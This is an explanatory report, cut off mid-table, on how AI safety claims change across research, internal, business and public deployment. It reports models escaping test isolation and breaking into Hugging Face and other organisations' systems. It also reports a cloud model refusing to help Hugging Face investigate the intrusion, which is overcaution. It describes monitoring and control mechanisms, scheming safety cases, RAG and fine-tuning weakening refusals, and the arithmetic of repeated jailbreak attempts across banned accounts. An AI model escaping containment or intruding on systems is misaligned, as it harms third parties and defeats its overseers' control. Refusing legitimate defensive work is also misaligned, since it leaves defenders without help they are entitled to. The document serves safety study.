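In July 2026, OpenAI was running cybersecurity evaluations on its own models and had reduced their safeguards to measure their full abilities. This is reasonable as long as the models can attack only the practice targets. According to OpenAI's policy proposals in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got past the controls that should have isolated them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), they also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

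Cybersecurity testers give a model a reason to attack something and remove whatever would hold it back, because they want to find out how capable it is. This creates two of the three conditions for harm, so safety depends entirely on preventing the third, opportunity. OpenAI had assumed that the test's isolation would do this. When the isolation failed, there was little else to prevent harm.

Monitoring might have been a second safeguard, but it did not cover every run in which a model could use tools. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI explains that it had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and on its largest reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and reward), which it considered the riskiest.

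OpenAI's written policy had a similar gap. Under the April 2025 version of its main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI required safeguards against a model's risks during development only once the model reached the "Critical" level of capability. OpenAI first gave a model that label on September 1, 2026, when *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached the level for cybersecurity. The model mainly responsible for the July break-in at Hugging Face was a different one, a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the requirement had not yet applied to it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company is rewriting the framework.

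OpenAI responded immediately by stopping its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed the paused work job by job. It also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold on August 18. OpenAI now requires stronger isolation around any model-written code, and it has designed its network controls so that one compromised component should not open a path to the internet.

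OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages staff, who should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. A safety claim that relies on such monitoring also assumes that the company will keep providing that computing power.

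Anthropic made a similar mistake in tests built by an outside partner. It told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four such incidents, in which the models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that protect the released versions.

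Anthropic had records of all four incidents but did not identify one of them, a break-in in January 2026, until August. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed the model could have reached the internet, but missed a set in which the model also had access. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious. A developer can in principle monitor its internal use closely, but it can overlook a break-in for months if it looks only where it expects trouble.

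### OpenAI's three stages

In October, OpenAI described its new training environment in *Securing our frontier model training environment* and noted that research settings differ from those in which customers use its products. Models in development may not have finished their safety and alignment training, which is meant to make them behave as their developer intends. The July incident is therefore weak evidence about how a released version of ChatGPT would behave. Likewise, a good record with customers does little to show that unfinished models are safe in the laboratory.

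OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI reviews both the model and the safeguards before a model moves to the next stage. The table follows a summary by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026).

| Stage | Use | What the model can reach | Main protections |
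|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Training, tests and research in isolated environments | Nothing outside, if the isolation holds | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Everyday work by OpenAI's staff | The internet, the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | Use by customers and the public | Whatever users connect | Alignment, classifiers and investigation after the fact |

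"Internal use" covers two very different settings. During research, OpenAI does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm, so it tries to isolate the model from anything important. In internal deployment, it ends that isolation by giving the model access to the company's own systems. OpenAI calls this a large change in risk, and it happens before any customer has used the model.

A model's clean record in research is weak evidence of how it will behave when the company uses it, because a model without access to the company's source code has had no chance to tamper with it. OpenAI therefore runs further tests before a model leaves isolation. Some check for specific failures, such as getting around security restrictions, while others replay records of real work by its internal coding agents to see how the new model would behave. When staff then use the model, it runs behind the same classifiers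 against cyberattacks and biological weapons that OpenAI plans to use for the public version. With few exceptions, employees who use OpenAI's coding agent must also turn on an automated reviewer that sends risky actions back to them for a decision.

Evidence from internal deployment should be more useful for the next step, since the model does real work with real tools. OpenAI reviews the alerts from this period before release. But its employees have little reason to attack the safeguards, so the company adds automated attacks and, for its most capable models, tests by outside organisations.

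OpenAI gives three reasons for strict controls on research. First, the models haven't completed their safety training and reviews. Second, researchers sometimes use much larger setups than any customer would, such as the 10,000 agents that OpenAI combined to solve the Navier–Stokes mathematics problem. Third, training involves huge numbers of actions that no person looks at individually.

An incident on September 20 tested the new arrangements. An agent in training got a limited connection to the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. But according to 日本時事新聞, the work stopped only after two and a half hours. If OpenAI treated this as a likely breach of a critical boundary, that is much longer than the half hour it had announced in August. The company paused training and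 evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added blocks at two independent layers.

OpenAI can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, and its system automatically stops the work if it detects that a model has reached the internet. Most of the delay in September came from people deciding what to do, so the automatic stop probably matters more than the 35-second cutoff, though it works only if the monitor detects the access. Isolation, unlike monitoring, can prevent the first harmful action, but when OpenAI used its own models to attack the isolation boundaries, they found new paths to the internet.

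### Safety cases for training runs

A safety case usually supports a decision to release a system. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published by OpenAI on September 28, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. OpenAI's initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, how staff operate the run, and the investigation of incidents of model misbehaviour.

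A safety case is harder to apply to a training run than to a product, because training changes the model. Suppose engineers test a snapshot on Monday and show that it can't escape its sandbox, the restricted environment it runs in. By Friday, further training may have given it new abilities. If they don't test it again, they are applying Monday's assessment to a different model, even though the name, the computers and the staff are the same.

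A convincing case would therefore have to forecast how much the model could improve before the next test, with a margin for error. It would also have to state what would make the engineers stop, because a run that has already cost a lot of money is tempting to finish. OpenAI's requirement to document safety before *continuing* a run helps, since it can make the company reconsider the evidence partway through.

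### Google DeepMind's undefined deployment

In its safety case about scheming by Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind argued that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it understood its own circumstances (situational awareness) and could act covertly as well as the best humans. Tests suggested that the model lacked at least one of these abilities. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* praises the clarity of the argument and the decision to publish it, but reports that the outside reviewers could not tell how widely Google meant the safety case to apply.

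"Internal deployment" might cover only a few research teams, or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and is responsible for Android, Chrome, Search and Gmail. If one employee in 10,000 seriously misused an internal model each year (an invented figure), a team of 500 could expect one case every 20 years, and the whole company 18 or 19 cases every year. The safety case concerned misaligned models, and the reviewers could not tell whether it was also meant to cover a model that schemes while a person misuses it.

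Wider internal use also weakens DeepMind's argument that a model would have to be exceptionally good at hiding to cause severe harm. DeepMind reasoned that people under normal oversight can't cause such harm, and that the model would be under similar oversight. The reviewers gave two accidents as counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, a bad software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

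One mistaken change had passed through an accepted route into an important system, without anyone having to hide anything. A model that helps write updates for Chrome might have access to such a route, while one that summarises research papers probably would not. Even if DeepMind's conclusion were right for a model used by a small research group, it could be wrong for the same model used across the company.

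The safety case also had no clear expiry condition, which becomes a problem as models get stronger. The case relies partly on models being unable to understand their circumstances well, but Google's engineers are working to improve that understanding because it makes the models more useful. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to specify what behaviour would make the case invalid.

They also described how a weaker model could make a later one more dangerous. Staff might come to rely on the weaker model to check safety code and stop checking it carefully themselves. If the model missed or introduced a flaw, a more capable successor could exploit it. An assessment of the successor would then have to cover both its abilities and how its predecessor had affected the company's defences.

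Some of these criticisms may have good answers that Google has not published. The six reviewers had little contact with DeepMind, and they could not tell whether the company had used the safety case in a real decision or written it as exploratory research. If it was only research, its vague scope did less harm, but nobody should cite it as the reason internal use is safe.

### METR's review of Anthropic

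In its August report, Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from misaligned models more likely in internal use than in external use. Its overall argument covers means, motive and opportunity, claiming that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment. Anthropic concludes that the risk as of July 15 was low.

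In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that conclusion for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples missing from the public version also made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

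METR's reason for agreeing matters a great deal for the next model. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has a 1% chance of having the means to cause a catastrophe, a 20% chance of having a motive and a 30% chance of having an opportunity. If the three are independent, the combined risk is 0.06%. If a stronger model has a 90% chance of having the means and the other two chances stay the same, the combined risk is 5.4%, which is 90 times as high. The risk would no longer be low, even if the new model were no worse aligned than the old one and worked under the same monitoring.

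The real increase could be larger, since a more capable model may also be better at finding gaps in its permissions. Anthropic acknowledges that its models might already be better at acting covertly than it believes, and that such abilities could change suddenly with scale. METR's agreement therefore isn't a precedent for a much stronger model. To make the case for one, Anthropic would need better evidence about alignment or monitoring, the parts of the argument METR found less convincing.

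Wider use of the same model should matter less, provided the limit on its capabilities is real. A model that can't carry out sabotage in one team probably can't do so in ten. But more teams would mean more permissions to set correctly and more people who might skip a check. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August document, lists among its disclosures "an instance of unmonitored unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources". If the model's limited capabilities keep the risk low, one such lapse may do no harm. A stronger model could use the same lapse to carry out the sabotage that the safeguards were supposed to prevent.

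The October review was also fairly light, as Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, though it removed nothing. METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5. It again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

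METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on the same day. Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Readers therefore cannot judge for themselves how close the newest internal models are to the point where limited capability no longer keeps the risk low. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes giving outside assessors employee-like access and having them report quarterly or more often, which would at least keep their knowledge of internal use from falling several models behind.

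## What changes when businesses and vetted organisations use it?

When a developer uses its own model internally, it chooses the model's instructions, tools and monitoring. Organisations that buy access make many of these choices themselves. A customer may write the model's instructions, connect it to private files, fine-tune it, or sign a contract under which the developer keeps no record of what the model did. The developer's own protections also depend on how the customer accesses the model, even if the customer changes nothing.

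### Apps and developer interfaces

Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026, has classifiers that block some requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and a few other subjects. In Anthropic's own apps, a blocked request goes automatically to the most recent Claude Opus model, which at launch was the less capable Opus 4.8, and the app tells the user about the switch. According to Anthropic's system card for the model, a business that builds its own product on the API gets only a refusal by default, with a code for the reason. The business can write software to handle the refusal or turn on an automatic fallback to another model.

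Suppose a company uses the API to build a study app for biology students. At launch, Anthropic diverted most Fable requests about biology and chemistry because it preferred overly broad safeguards to a later release. A student who asked about cell division on claude.ai would probably have got an answer from Opus 4.8, while the same question in the study app might have produced an error. If the company turns on the fallback, its students get answers, but from a model the company may never have tested.

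The system prompt can matter even more. Anthropic tested Fable 5 through the API with no system prompt, and also in conditions matching claude.ai, with a near-final version of the site's system prompt.

| Test of Fable 5, June 2026 | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless responses to single harmful requests | 96.94% | 98.51% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests on sensitive subjects | 0.01% | 0.49% |
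| Appropriate behaviour in long conversations on child safety | 88% | 96% |
| Appropriate behaviour in long conversations on suicide and self-harm | 58% | 96% |

In the long conversations, a Claude model played a user whose aims and tactics Anthropic's experts had specified, and Fable passed only if it behaved appropriately throughout. The samples were small, but the gap between 58% and 96% is too wide for the margins of error (14 and 6 points, respectively) to explain. Even without a system prompt, Fable scored over 99% on single messages about suicide and self-harm, so a business that tested only single messages would have missed the problem.

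The 58% was also lower than the 70% Mythos Preview had scored under the same conditions. Anthropic's reviewers found that the new model more often suggested substitutes for self-harm, which is clinically contested advice, and applied diagnoses the user hadn't mentioned. Before the release, Anthropic rewrote the claude.ai prompt to discourage both. The new prompt worked less well against the model's tendency to endorse self-harm as an effective way of coping.

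A model used through the API gets none of these instructions unless the customer writes them. Neither column of the table matches this case exactly, because almost nobody deploys a model with an empty prompt. If a shop's prompt covers only parcels and refunds, and a distressed customer starts talking about suicide, the 58% is probably the closer estimate. Anthropic encourages developers to add safeguards comparable to its own wherever users may be in distress, but a shop may not expect such conversations. The API model also lacks smaller corrections. For example, the claude.ai prompt directs people with eating disorders to a working helpline, while the model on the API may still recommend one that has closed.

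Copying Anthropic's approach wouldn't remove the need for testing, because a system prompt can also make a model behave worse. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 behaved appropriately in 92% of the child safety conversations through the API but only 85% on claude.ai. Test results also go out of date quickly, because Anthropic updates its prompts and classifiers on a different schedule from its models. By June 11, two days after Fable 5's release, it had changed how the safeguard against helping rival AI developers worked.

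### A disputed election test

The choice of interface also matters when outsiders test a model. The Los Angeles Times opinion article *AI doesn't have all the answers* (2024) described a test in which experts judged half of several models' answers to election questions inaccurate. One answer, from Meta's Llama 2, described a nonexistent service that let Californians vote by text message. The testers had used developer interfaces and acknowledged, in the version the Las Vegas Sun printed, that these don't always give the same answers as the public chatbots. A Meta spokesperson said that Llama 2 was for developers and that the public would not use it to ask about elections. But the public could already use it through other companies' chatbots, such as Poe and Perplexity Labs.

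A test through the developer interface (API) can misrepresent the developer's own chatbot and still be relevant to the public. If a local newspaper builds a voting guide on the API, its readers get the model without the protections of the developer's website, plus whatever the newspaper has added.

### Documents and tools

Many businesses connect a model to their own documents. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection for passages related to the user's question and puts them in the prompt, so the model can base its answer on them. This usually makes answers more accurate, but it may also make them less safe, even when the documents are harmless.

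An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, tested how retrieved documents affect the safety of 11 models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several versions of Llama. They asked each model 5,592 harmful questions, first alone and then with the five most relevant paragraphs from Wikipedia, and used an automated judge to decide which answers were unsafe. Eight of the 11 models gave unsafe answers much more often with the documents. The share of unsafe answers from Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model, rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

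The obvious explanation is that Wikipedia contains some dangerous information, but only 5.3% of the retrieved sets of paragraphs included a harmful answer. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers 31.5% of the time with those sets and 7.9% of the time with the harmless ones. Weighting the two rates by how often each kind of set came up gives the overall figure:

$$0.947 \times 7.9\% + 0.053 \times 31.5\% \approx 9.2\%$$

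About four fifths of the unsafe answers followed harmless documents. Sometimes the model used a document for a new purpose, such as drawing on a passage about how police track vehicles by GPS to advise on evading pursuit. In other cases it added dangerous details from its own training, despite instructions to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that a request to summarise sources looks so unlike the examples in safety training that the model no longer treats the subject as dangerous.

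The effect varied widely between models. With harmless documents, GPT-4o's unsafe answers rose from 3.6% to 11.4%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose only from 0.3% to 0.7%. Google's Gemma-7B appeared to stay safe mainly because it was bad at using documents. In a separate test, it refused 22% of innocent questions.

A later study supports only part of this finding. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, gave five small open-weight models 346 harmful questions under four conditions: no documents, documents including one with the answer, documents on the same subject without the answer, and random harmless documents. Every model was least safe when the documents included the answer. Llama-3.1-8B answered 6.4% of the harmful questions correctly with no documents and 41.3% when the documents included the answer. Documents on the same subject without the answer left three models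 about as safe as with no documents or safer, made one slightly less safe, and made Qwen-2.5-7B clearly less safe. Random documents made all five safer, so a longer prompt alone does not explain the harm.

The two studies suggest that harmless documents weaken refusals in some models but not others, and that documents containing dangerous answers weaken refusals in nearly all models. A customer can't tell which kind of model it has from how the model behaves without documents. Qwen was the third safest of the five without documents and the least safe when given documents containing the answer. Evidence is limited for the models that businesses were buying in late 2026, because Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out commercial models, whose terms of service would have prohibited the questions.

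How much this matters depends on which documents the model draws on. If a dangerous answer comes from Wikipedia, the model has only saved the user a search. But if an assistant summarises a chemical company's internal manuals for any employee who asks, it may reveal what only a few specialists used to know.

A model's tools and permissions determine what harm a bad answer can do. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an outside test of resistance to prompt injection, but that it still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal. If a law firm lets its assistant send email as well as read case files, a mistake could send a client's file to the opposing side. Anthropic can measure in its own tests how often the model makes such mistakes, but the firm sets the permissions.

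### Fine-tuning

Some customers train the model further on their own examples. The resulting model has different weights from the one the developer tested, and it may refuse harmful requests less reliably even if the examples contain nothing harmful.

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained two small open-weight models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on general question-and-answer data with the safety-related questions removed. They then gave the 150 resulting versions 440 unsafe instructions. In every case, the training made the model comply substantially more often. Llama models trained on the same data with the same settings complied with between 73% and 82% of the instructions, depending on the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices made during training. Two businesses could therefore train the same model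 in the same way and end up with products that comply with unsafe instructions at noticeably different rates.

Fraser and colleagues also trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions. Compliance rose much less, which suggests that the harm comes mostly from the new content rather than from the training process. A provider that screens customers' training data for harmful examples will miss the problem, because this data would pass.

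General safety tests may miss it as well. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusals of general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. On adversarial prompts about fair lending, it refused 8.3% before fine-tuning and none afterwards, while the share of answers that justified decisions by characteristics such as sex or religion rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. The rise in biased answers is more convincing than the small drop in refusals, but all the fair-lending percentages are multiples of one in 24, so the test may have had as few as 24 prompts. Seth and colleagues work for Lexsi Labs, which offers commercial licences for the software they used to find and repair such problems.

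The drop was larger in the medical example. After training on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors, Llama-3.2-3B refused 57.5% of the harmful requests in a standard test, down from 87.0%. Its score on medical exam questions stayed about the same, so a hospital that checked only medical knowledge would have missed the drop in refusals. The best repairs raised refusals to 72%.

Specialised training doesn't always make a model less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical models with the general models they came from. Safety was worse in Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe but consistently better in UltraMedical, and in MedGemma the effect depended on the model's size. Medical training can apparently preserve safety, but developers have to aim for it. A developer's safety claim about its released model is weak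 evidence about a customer's fine-tuned version until somebody tests that version, preferably on the dangers of its own field.

### Monitoring and privacy

Under a zero-retention contract, classifiers can still block a request as it arrives, but the provider can't look back at what else the same user asked. Suppose an attacker splits a ransomware project into 200 innocent-looking requests and a classifier blocks two of them. The attacker loses only those two answers. If the provider had kept records, an analyst could have used the two blocks to find the other 198 requests and the account behind them.

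This was Anthropic's reason for requiring 30 days' retention of all traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability, including traffic through other companies' cloud platforms. It promised not to train on the data, to log every time a person looked at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. According to Anthropic's June guidance, a workspace, enterprise organisation or cloud subscription that could reach these models could not have zero retention, even for older models. A business that wanted both Fable 5 and zero retention had to set them up separately, or stay with older models.

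Anthropic later wrote that customers generally accepted that data retention helped security, but that many, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models that required it. A bank or hospital may have legal duties about who holds its clients' data and where. If so, a provider's promise not to misuse the data doesn't solve the problem, because the provider would still hold it.

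Competition added to the pressure. On August 19, OpenAI announced that it was testing Private Safety Processing. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that the system is meant to find patterns of misuse across related requests and send OpenAI a narrowly defined warning, without OpenAI keeping the business's data. The next day, an Anthropic employee said the company had been working with more than 100 customers on a system that would keep the data on the customers' own infrastructure, though The Stack still expected the 30-day rule to survive.

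CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported that Anthropic had relaxed the rule by early September, less than three months after introducing it. Eligible businesses are exempt until they can use the customer-held system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic planned to introduce in phases from autumn 2026.

These designs protect privacy better than the June rule, but each gives up some ability to detect misuse. A narrowly defined warning can report only the patterns someone defined in advance. If researchers discover a new jailbreak in October, nobody can search September's conversations for it unless someone kept them. Customer-held records make that search possible, but an attacker with stolen accounts at ten companies could look like a minor nuisance to each of them. If the attacker is an employee, the alerts may go to that employee's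 colleagues.

A safety claim that relies on finding slow or scattered attacks may hold for the public chatbot without holding for a business with zero data retention. This does not mean that such a business is likely to misuse a model.

### Vetted access

Some organisations need the very abilities that the public safeguards block. Anthropic began giving selected defenders access to such abilities in April 2026 through Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that protect important software and infrastructure. In June it upgraded them to Mythos 5 and announced a second programme for biologists. The plans at that point were as follows:

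| Access | Who gets it | Cybersecurity classifiers | Biology and chemistry classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Anyone | On | On |
| Project Glasswing | Selected cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers | Lifted | On |
| Biology programme | A small number of researchers at life science organisations | On | Lifted |

Anthropic used the name Mythos 5 for both restricted versions, although each lacks different safeguards. Testing how the Glasswing version responds to a request for an exploit therefore doesn't show how the biologists' version would respond. OpenAI also has vetted-access programmes, which include a model called GPT-6 Cyber.

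The vetting largely concerns organisations and their purposes. Anthropic chose the Glasswing partners, consults the US government about adding more, and planned a process through which other security organisations could apply. For biology, it wanted vetted users with specific beneficial projects. Anthropic learns much more from this vetting than it knows about an ordinary subscriber. But a security company may have hundreds of employees, and Anthropic depends on the company to decide which of them should use the model and to remove their access when they leave.

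Vetting controls access to much stronger cyberattack abilities. In one test, Anthropic asked its models to turn known crashes in an old version of Firefox's JavaScript engine into working attacks, without the browser's usual sandbox in the way. Mythos 5 succeeded in 221 of 250 attempts (88.4%). Opus 4.8, which takes over in the apps when Fable blocks a request, succeeded in 8.8%. The UK's AI Security Institute judged that Mythos 5 could attack small, poorly defended company networks once it was already inside them.

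Someone who steals a Glasswing account gets those abilities without having to defeat the cybersecurity classifiers, but the model's trained refusals remain. Without its outer safeguards, Mythos 5 still responded harmlessly to 97% of single harmful requests in Anthropic's general test. That test covered 16 policy areas and did not measure how the model treats a thief who poses as a security engineer. The June rule also left Anthropic with 30 days of records, and Anthropic can close an account once it knows about the theft.

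Misuse of a company's access may be difficult to detect, because the legitimate work looks like the crime. Suppose a security company sends 10,000 requests a month that involve attacking software, and someone with stolen access adds 50. A monitor that flags every such request would be wrong more than 99% of the time. Better clues would be a login from a new place, activity at odd hours, or a target that the company has no permission to test, and the company is often better placed than Anthropic to spot them. A dishonest employee is even harder to catch, since the login and the hours would be normal. The employee does risk being identified and prosecuted, which an anonymous user may not.

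Security teams complain that safeguards stop them from doing their jobs. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), written for the security company Cisco, describes models that refuse to untangle malicious code or explain an exploit to the people trying to stop it. During the July break-in by OpenAI's models, Hugging Face asked its usual cloud model to help investigate, and the model refused. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with fewer restrictions, and lost time doing so. Bianco points out that most organisations lack the expertise to switch models in the middle of an attack. He recommends that security teams measure how often their models refuse and keep a fallback ready.

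Bianco probably overstates when he writes that attackers avoid this penalty entirely. An attacker who moves to an open-weight model to avoid refusals also gives up the strongest commercial models, although Bianco argues that open-weight models have mostly closed the gap. His complaint about defenders is stronger. Vetted access is meant to solve their problem, but it only helps organisations that have already enrolled, and a company that has just discovered a break-in can't wait for its application to be reviewed. Even enrolled defenders need a fallback, because Anthropic suspended access to Mythos 5 along with Fable 5 in June.

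## What changes when anyone can use it without being identified?

A provider that opens a system to the public loses most of the information about users that it would get from vetting and contracts, so it doesn't know who is asking or why. People whose requests fail can keep trying, under new names if necessary. Public use is also so large that failures too rare to show up in testing will eventually occur.

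### Unknown people with unknown purposes

In one of Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5 before its release in June 2026, a user asked for the warning signs that an adult is grooming a child. A worried parent might ask this, and so might an abuser who wants to avoid suspicion. The model identified the risk of misuse but only added warnings to its answer, which gave more specific examples of what abusers say than Mythos Preview's had. Those examples would help a school counsellor whose employer has a contract with Anthropic, but on a public site anyone who asks gets the same answer.

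Users can say who they are, but the model can't check. Someone who wants to break into a company's computers can claim to have the company's written permission to test them. In September, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted such unverifiable claims somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. The provider can let the model accept these claims, which helps some liars, or restrict a subject for everyone, which turns away honest users.

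### Repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt to get past a system's safeguards succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If each attempt has a probability *p* = 0.001 of succeeding, the chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%, in 1,000 attempts and about 95% in 3,000. A tester who stopped after 100 attempts would have about a 90% chance of seeing no success.

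It matters a great deal whether attempts are independent. Suppose instead that 1% of harmful tasks get past the safeguards one time in ten, and the other 99% never do. The average success rate is still 0.001, but someone who makes 1,000 attempts at one randomly chosen task has only about a 1% chance of success. Repetition helps only if the safeguards sometimes fail on that task. Real attackers also learn from their failures, so their later attempts may be better than their first.

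Anthropic tested repeated attempts with an automated attacker that tried to get other models to complete short hacking tasks. The attacker was built on a helpful-only version of Opus 4.7. It had up to 400 turns per task and could rewind the conversation whenever the safeguards blocked it. It succeeded on 73% of the tasks against Opus 4.7, 57% against Opus 4.8 and 5% against Fable 5.

The 5% has two possible explanations. One is that every turn had the same independent chance of success, about 1 in 7,800, in which case an attacker with 5,400 turns would complete any given task half the time. The other is that a few tasks were harmless enough for the safeguards to let through, in which case thousands of extra turns would help the attacker little. The second explanation seems more likely, because Anthropic describes the tasks as mostly simple, some no harder than encrypting files on a remote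 server. A longer test would show which explanation is correct.

### Bans and new accounts

Hundreds of failed attempts from one account are easy to notice. Suppose a provider bans any account after 20 failures. With the same invented success rate of 0.001, the results are as follows:

| Situation | Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| One account, no bans | 1,000 | 63% |
| One account, banned after 20 failures | 20 | 2% |
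| Fifty accounts, each banned after 20 failures | 1,000 | 63% |
| Fifty accounts, but the provider blocks the technique after the fifth ban | 100 | 10% |

The ban works very well against someone who has only one account, but an attacker who can open 50 can get around it by paying for the other 49. If each account costs $2 for a phone number and an email address, the attacker pays about $100 to get back to 63%. An identity check would raise that price because the attacker would need 50 convincing identities, though criminals do buy stolen ones.

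A new account also lets the attacker hide earlier requests. Anthropic's reviewers found that Mythos 5 was good at judging a conversation as a whole. When a simulated user asked for the parts of an influence campaign one at a time, it declined the later parts because of what the earlier ones had already assembled. In other tests, it rejected attempts to "start fresh" halfway through. If the attacker switches to a second account, the model sees none of the earlier conversation, but the attacker still remembers everything that worked.

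The provider's best response is to improve the classifier, as in the last row of the table. An improved classifier makes the technique fail for every account, including those the attacker hasn't opened yet, whereas a ban removes only one account. To build one, the provider has to find out what the technique was, which is much of the reason Anthropic wanted to keep records of Fable's traffic. The provider also has to act quickly, because an attacker who already has a working exploit will still have it after a ban.

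### Rare failures at scale

Some failures in public use involve no attacker. In Anthropic's tests on claude.ai, Fable 5 responded harmlessly to 99.95% of single messages suggesting a risk of suicide or self-harm. If the public sent a million such messages a week (an invented number), a failure rate of 0.05% would mean 500 harmful answers a week. Given the margin of error, the number could be anywhere from zero to about 1,400.

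More users also means more effort spent on attacks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the model as deployed to "hundreds of millions of people". If one in a million of the first 100 million spent ten hours trying to break the safeguards, those 100 people would put in 1,000 hours, about as much as Anthropic's public bug bounty had produced by launch.

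### One model in two configurations

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which has the same weights, to a small number of vetted organisations. Anthropic could no longer rely on knowing who Fable 5's users were, so it relied on classifiers that judge their requests.

The new classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers to copy its abilities. Another set covers work on building frontier language models, such as designing the software for very large training runs. For cybersecurity, Anthropic screens all traffic with a probe, a simple detector that reads the model's internal activity. The probe sends anything suspicious to a separate language model, and the two results together determine whether the conversation is blocked. Checking all traffic is practical because the language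 model, which is slower and presumably more expensive, processes only a small part of it.

Anthropic reported that the classifiers triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. In 100 million sessions, that could mean up to five million interruptions, mostly for students, programmers and others with no bad intentions. The newsletter Understanding AI headlined its account of the filters *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* accepted the cybersecurity and biology filters as frustrating but consistent with Anthropic's views, and criticized only the limits on AI development.

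Anthropic tested Mythos 5 without safeguards to find out what the model could do, and ran the same test on Fable 5 to find out what the public could do. The test, ExploitBench, is a set of 41 known vulnerabilities in the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Mythos 5 ran code of its own choosing in more than half the cases. On Fable 5, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns.

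Since Opus 4.8 takes over when the classifiers object, Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gives the public no more help with cyberattacks than Opus 4.8 already did. The conclusion is reasonable for people who ask openly, and nobody in the ExploitBench runs was trying to hide anything. But someone who gets past the classifiers is no longer using a system with the abilities of Opus 4.8. They are using Mythos 5. The safety claim for the public therefore depends almost entirely on how hard the classifiers are to beat, and Anthropic reported several attempts to find out:

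| Attackers | What they attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
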